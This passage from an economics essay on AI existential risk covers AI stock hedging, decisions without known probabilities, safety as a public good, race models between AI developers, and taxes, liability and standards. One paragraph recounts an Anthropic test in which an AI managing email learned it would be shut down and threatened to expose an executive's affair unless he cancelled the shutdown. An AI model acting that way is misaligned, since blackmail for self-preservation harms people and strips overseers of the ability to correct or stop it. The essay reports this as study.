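The finding is surprising and calls for caution. A release moves yields only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected, so a better model can lower yields if it falls short of the rumours. The sample covers two years and few major releases, and the longer yields stay low after a release, the more other news could explain it. Most importantly, the interpretation assumes that bond buyers share in the gains from AI.

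The economist Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board drops that assumption. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a "singularity" that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's share of it by half. The household ends up with 25 per cent less, because the gains go to the owners of private AI companies whose shares it cannot buy. Publicly traded AI stocks do well in a singularity, so people buy them as partial insurance and drive up their price. The table shows how many times more investors pay for a dollar of dividends from AI stocks than from other stocks:

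| Chance of a singularity per year | No extinction risk | One singularity in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

High prices for AI stocks could therefore reflect fear as well as optimism. Extinction risk lowers the premium because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

The same mechanism reverses the argument about interest rates. A household that fears losing a quarter of its consumption saves more. With Chen's parameters, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a singularity lowers the real interest rate on a safe one-year loan from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent. Those rates are unrealistically high, but the direction would be the same at lower ones. The fall in yields after AI releases might then mean that investors took transformative AI more seriously and expected others to benefit from it.

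The paper illustrates how hedging could explain stock prices but does not show that it does. AI agents wrote most of it from an outline by Chen, who warns in his preface that one result is wrong as written. That result, on whether households would block AI development that benefits society overall, does not affect the calculation of stock prices. But the model assumes the size of the household's loss rather than estimating it, and a household that gained from a singularity would have no reason to buy this insurance.

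### Acting without known probabilities

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. A champagne maker who knows what fraction of bottles will burst can treat the breakage as a regular cost, but someone starting an unprecedented business has no such figure. The survival of humanity after transformative AI is an extreme case of Knight's uncertainty, because there is only one humanity and it has never gone through this transition.

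One response is that people who have to act cannot avoid assigning probabilities. Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that a person's beliefs can be measured by the bets she would accept. If the probabilities implied by her bets are inconsistent, someone can offer her a set of bets that she would accept but that loses her money whatever happens. On this view, a government that refuses to estimate existential risk still reveals an estimate through its spending decisions.

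Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many sensible people do not act as if they assign a single probability to each uncertain event. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they win on red or on black. No single probability for the second urn can justify both choices, since red and black cannot both have a probability below one half. Expected-value theorists call this preference a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to treat a guess differently from a known frequency.

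How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. Many pandemic measures are worth their cost whatever the probability of extinction. Deciding whether to build a dangerous AI is harder. With θ at 2, Jones's limit on extinction risk is 4.9 per cent for an AI that brings 10 per cent growth. This limit falls between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the researchers' latest mean of 18.3 per cent, though those two estimates do not measure exactly the same thing.

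Someone who maximises expected value can take a weighted average of the two, but to justify going ahead she would have to give the superforecasters about three-quarters of the weight. A planner who prepares for the worst case in the range would refuse. Another rule, from the economist Truman Bewley, is to leave the status quo only if the change looks better under every probability in the range. This rule favours the status quo, but people can reasonably disagree about which course that is here. A halt would be a change because companies are already building ever more powerful AI, but so would an AI that could transform or end human life.

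Better estimates of the risk would be valuable to this society because they could reverse its decision. If its utility were close to logarithmic, however, Jones's limit would be 35 per cent, well above both estimates, and the society would go ahead whichever group of forecasters it believed. A disagreement about how much people would enjoy being far richer can therefore affect the decision more than a fiftyfold disagreement about the risk.

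## Why safety is underprovided and what economists can add

Most of the calculations so far assume a single planner who weighs every benefit against every loss. Real decisions belong to companies, voters and governments, each of which bears only part of the harm. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published in May 2026, Andrew Leigh describes extinction risk as a balance between two stocks:

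π = π(A, D)

The probability of extinction, π, rises with dangerous capability, A, and falls with defensive capacity, D. For AI, A includes more powerful and more independent systems, while D includes alignment research, testing, and institutions that can delay a release. For engineered pandemics, A includes cheap DNA synthesis, and D includes rapid diagnosis and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly.

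Leigh argues that economies invest too readily in capability (A) and too little in defence (D), because capability brings its owner profit or strategic advantage, while most of the benefit of defence goes to other people. He acknowledges that some advances add to both stocks. Better modelling of viruses, for example, helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. Governments therefore can't simply tax A and subsidise D.

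### Who pays for safety

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The table uses a value of $10 million per life in the first three rows and $2 million for the whole world, where most people are poorer.

| Who decides | Lives that count | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A company with 5,000 owners and staff | 5,000 | $50,000 |
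| Australia | 28 million | $280 million |
| United States | 340 million | $3.4 billion |
| The whole world | 8 billion | $16 billion |

The measure's benefit to the world is sixteen times its cost, but neither the company nor Australia would buy it alone. Five countries of Australia's size could split the bill at $200 million each. But if one dropped out, the other four would still gain by paying $250 million each, so every country has a reason to be the one that drops out. Economists call such a measure a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they pay.

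Free-riding cannot explain why the United States spends so little, since it would gain from this measure even if it paid the whole bill. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about their much larger programme. Part of the explanation is that voters seldom see a benefit from prevention. Suppose a programme halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe. Over a four-year term, it has about a 2 per cent chance of preventing one. Otherwise, voters pay for the programme and the outcome is the same as without it. Even when the programme works, nobody can point to the disaster that didn't happen. Many rich countries still lacked protective equipment when Covid arrived, despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and Zika.

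People not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, and they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. They could in principle pay for safety work, because a government can borrow now and leave the debt to later taxpayers, who will exist only if humanity survives. But they cannot ask a government to do this, so whether it does depends on how much present voters care about them.

Leigh adds that policymakers may underestimate risks that have little historical record. Limited evidence can also lead people to overestimate risks, so it explains low spending only if people tend to ignore dangers that have never caused a disaster.

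### A race that both developers would rather slow

Competition gives AI companies a further reason to neglect safety, because a careful company may lose to a hasty one. Suppose two companies are close to building an AI worth 100 to whoever finishes first and nothing to the other. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins nine times out of ten. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are careful, 15 per cent if one hurries and 20 per cent if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each company a further 100. One company's expected payoff is:

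| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 42.5 | −6.5 |
| It hurries | 61.5 | 20 |

When both companies are careful, each gets 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100, or 42.5, which is better than the 20 each gets when both hurry. But each does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry, and the risk is four times as high as if both were careful. Neither company counts the loss to everyone else.

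Now suppose that a catastrophe would cost each company 400 instead of 100:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 27.5 | −51.5 |
| It hurries | 16.5 | −40 |

Neither company would now break a pact if it trusted the other to keep it. But a company that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry, and both then do worse than if nobody built the AI. An agreement needs penalties when the loss is lower, because each company gains by cheating, but at the higher loss it may be enough if each can check what the other is doing.

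*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap in a richer model. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In an article about the model, UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

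Merging AI companies would not necessarily be safer. In an earlier model by one of the three economists, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), adding players makes the race less reckless, and whether a given level of risk-taking can last depends only on the most reckless player. A race is dangerous in both models, but a third competitor makes it worse only in the later one.

Sharing the prize can weaken the incentive to hurry. In the first table, if the winner had to give the loser 30 per cent of the prize, hurrying against a careful rival would bring 41.1, slightly less than being careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a related idea, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. It also describes an older model in which competitors have good reason to cut their own safety spending and knowing more about who is ahead can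 increase the danger. Inspectors monitoring an agreement should therefore report whether a company is following the safety rules, but not how close it is to winning.

The race models help explain why AI companies call for limits while continuing to build. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Evaluators slow a company only a little and could later check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, but slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. Common rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals, so a company's support for them is weak evidence of its motives.

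### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

Even without a race, society has to decide how quickly to use a technology whose dangers it does not yet know. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* for adopting such a technology gradually when harm is irreversible and people can learn by waiting.

In their numerical example, each sector can keep an old technology that improves by 2 per cent a year or switch to a new one that starts out equally good but improves faster. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is harmful, in which case a disaster reveals this after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then cannot switch back and suffer permanent damage. The probability that the technology is harmful falls with each year without a disaster, reaching 8 per cent after 20 years.

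A sector should switch once

extra output this year > μλη × (old output lost + net damage)

where the bracket contains discounted totals over all future time. The probability that the technology is harmful is μ, the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if it is harmful is λ, and the chance that a sector cannot switch back is η. Their product starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the formula gives these dates for switching:

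| Damage, as a multiple of the sector's output | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | By 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster progress brings forward adoption in the least harmful sectors but delays it in the others, because damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year adds up to 71 times its first-year value. At 3.8 per cent growth, it adds up to 500 times. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster progress always favours earlier adoption.

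However, the model cannot describe a growth explosion. If the technology improved by more than 4 per cent a year, the future would have infinite value and the formula would break down. The model also assumes that people survive the disaster and that half of the sectors can return to the old technology, so it applies more to misuse and disruption than to extinction.

An even more important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that evidence of harm arrives at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, so people can learn by waiting. If dangers appear only when the technology is used, people learn little by waiting and may learn more by trying it in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman list this as a question for later work. They also treat adoption as the dangerous step, but with AI, building the system may itself be dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024)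 instead treats research as irreversible, because people cannot unlearn how to build a bomb.

### Taxes, liability, standards and public research

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. In their example, a firm in the most harmful sector counts 2.2 of the 5 units of damage. When the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the firm switches to it in year 31 instead of year 43.

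A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage the firm ignores. For that sector, the right tax starts at 99 per cent of output and falls to 14 per cent by year 43, as the technology comes to look safer. But to set such taxes, the government needs to know the expected damage in each sector. A single rate for all sectors cannot change which sectors adopt first, and those where the technology does the most harm may be the first to adopt it. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. In such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while banning the technology in high-risk ones until it has proved safer.

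A tax on existential risk is hard to set because nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough. If releasing an AI system adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the tax should be $3.4 billion, counting only American lives. A risk estimate ten times higher would raise the tax to $34 billion.

An advantage of liability is that a court can set damages after it knows how much harm a company has caused. This works when a car has faulty brakes. But a company worth $1 trillion can pay for at most 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid killing a billion people rather than 100,000, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. Courts could partly fix this by making companies pay punitive damages for small accidents that might have become catastrophes, though some catastrophes may happen without a small accident first.

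A race also weakens ordinary caution. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race in which rivals share the ruin equally, so the prospect of ruin doesn't affect whether each one moves first or waits. Tan calculates how much private liability would restore a reason to wait. If the danger is extinction, a company would have to pay this in advance, for example as an insurance premium, because of the limits just described.

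Liability can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it seemed that product liability might expand. Such a fall would be a loss in medicine, but it might be welcome in a field where inventions were dangerous.

Standards, such as compulsory tests before release, require less knowledge of what the damage would cost. They also bind every competitor, so a careful company does not fall behind. Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity works better than a tax when damage rises steeply and the cost of compliance does not. This is a reason to prefer standards where a slightly more capable system could be far more dangerous. But a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and a rule in one country does not bind developers in another.

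Public safety research adds to D directly. Companies underinvest in it because their rivals can use the results for free, which is also why publishing those results is good for society. But a company that finds safety cheaper may spend the savings on going faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if there are few firms, but raises that risk if there are many. This result makes restrictions on computing power a poor tool when there are few firms. A cautious public AI project may do better, because it can lead private developers to be more careful too.

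### Why economists have written so little about extinction

Economists have studied public goods, races and taxes on harm for decades, but few have applied these tools to extinction. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) was an early exception, warning that an arms race could pose an existential threat. Four years later, Naudé called both a singularity and existential risk from AI "still science fiction", but urged economists to study them, along with growth collapse, the physical limits of growth and policy for fat-tailed risks. He feared that the subject would otherwise lose credibility through its association with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight in today's decisions.

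Naudé's scepticism rested on the idea that AI systems maximise expected utility in "small worlds", where someone has already specified the possible outcomes. That describes a chess program well but today's systems poorly. Leigh recounts a test by Anthropic in which an AI managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Although nobody had listed blackmail as an option, the AI threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown, and most other leading models usually did the same. The test was artificial and provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

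Economists have since done much of what Naudé asked for, at least on the theoretical side. Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have modelled the choice between growth and survival, and Gan has modelled the timing of AI development. Others have studied how reliance on AI could erode knowledge. Measurement has advanced much less, and economists still have no reliable estimate of how far spending on AI safety lowers the risk.

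In the CESifo working paper *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) predicted roughly this pattern. They blame it on what the economist George Akerlof calls a bias towards "hardness", a preference for mathematical models and precise numbers over verbal argument and expert judgement. Journals mostly accept abstract theory, estimates of the effect of one event on one outcome, and models that combine the two. They rarely accept forecasts, interviews or historical case studies as the main evidence. Since careers depend heavily on publishing in five journals, a young economist who spends years on an important question that lacks good data takes a serious professional risk.

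Their main example is climate change. In William Nordhaus's early model, the share of world output lost to warming is

0.00236 × (warming in °C)²

In the kind of formula economists have used to estimate climate damage, three degrees of warming reduces output by 2 per cent, and ten degrees, which would make much of the world uninhabitable, reduces it by only 24 per cent. Noy and Noy argue that economists chose such formulas because they are easy to work with, and that they left out extreme outcomes because historical data contain no examples of them.

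Noy and Noy concede that the norms they criticise have good reasons behind them. Economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and they state their mechanisms precisely. This precision matters most where nobody can check a prediction. Because Jones published his equations, readers can find the error in how his spending model counts costs, which a purely verbal argument could have hidden. The valid complaint is against journals that reject every other kind of evidence, and many economists share it. In a survey that Noy and Noy cite, a majority wanted more research on important questions, even if it identified causes less cleanly.

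Noy and Noy were too pessimistic about publication when they wrote that speculative work on AI seemed unlikely to reach the leading journals. By the end of 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*, a respected journal though not one of the top five, had published both Jones's *The AI Dilemma* and Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. But both are mathematical theory, the kind of work on the long term that Noy and Noy thought economists already did well. Norms may not be the only obstacle. Noy and Noy suspect that most economists had not heard of longtermism, and many may also consider extinction too unlikely to be worth their time.

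### What economists could work on

Noy and Noy suggest persuading senior economists first, because they edit the journals, influence hiring and have secure jobs. Others have drawn up lists of questions.

The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) of Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute covers all global catastrophes and notes that economists writing about them have focused almost exclusively on climate change. It asks how the death tolls of past pandemics and wars are distributed, how long the effects of a catastrophe last, and which preventive measures are worth their cost. It also asks how to reward accurate long-term forecasts when the forecasters may not live to see the outcome, and how an impatient government could commit itself to policies that benefit later generations.

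More recent proposals focus on AI. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers that cites work from 2026, suggests choosing a specific danger first and then looking for relevant economics. One of its examples comes from contract theory. An employer who does not know everything an employee might do can often do best by paying a fixed share of the results, but the proof assumes that no action could severely harm the employer. An AI system might be able to cause such harm, so economists would need to work out how much usefulness to give up for safety. The guide notes that work on such extreme cases may be hard to publish, which is also a reason to expect that few people have studied them.

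In *Economists, mobilize*, the blogger and former economist joelbkr gives economists a shorter and more urgent list of questions: when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He considers studies of how older AI tools affected particular jobs a distraction. He instead proposes randomised trials of AI on real technical work, regular surveys of technical workers, and difficult open-ended tasks that people and AI systems attempt under the same conditions.

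His programme would improve forecasts of how fast A is growing, but it would reveal little about D. To choose between a tax, a standard and more research, governments also need to know how much each one reduces the risk. The Oxford agenda includes this question for catastrophes in general. For AI, economists could start with observable outcomes, such as how often a safety test catches a fault that its designers planted, and what each additional fault costs to find. AI companies hold most of the data needed for this, so joelbkr also asks which information would be most useful to get from them. Regulators would need to know this before writing a sensible disclosure rule.
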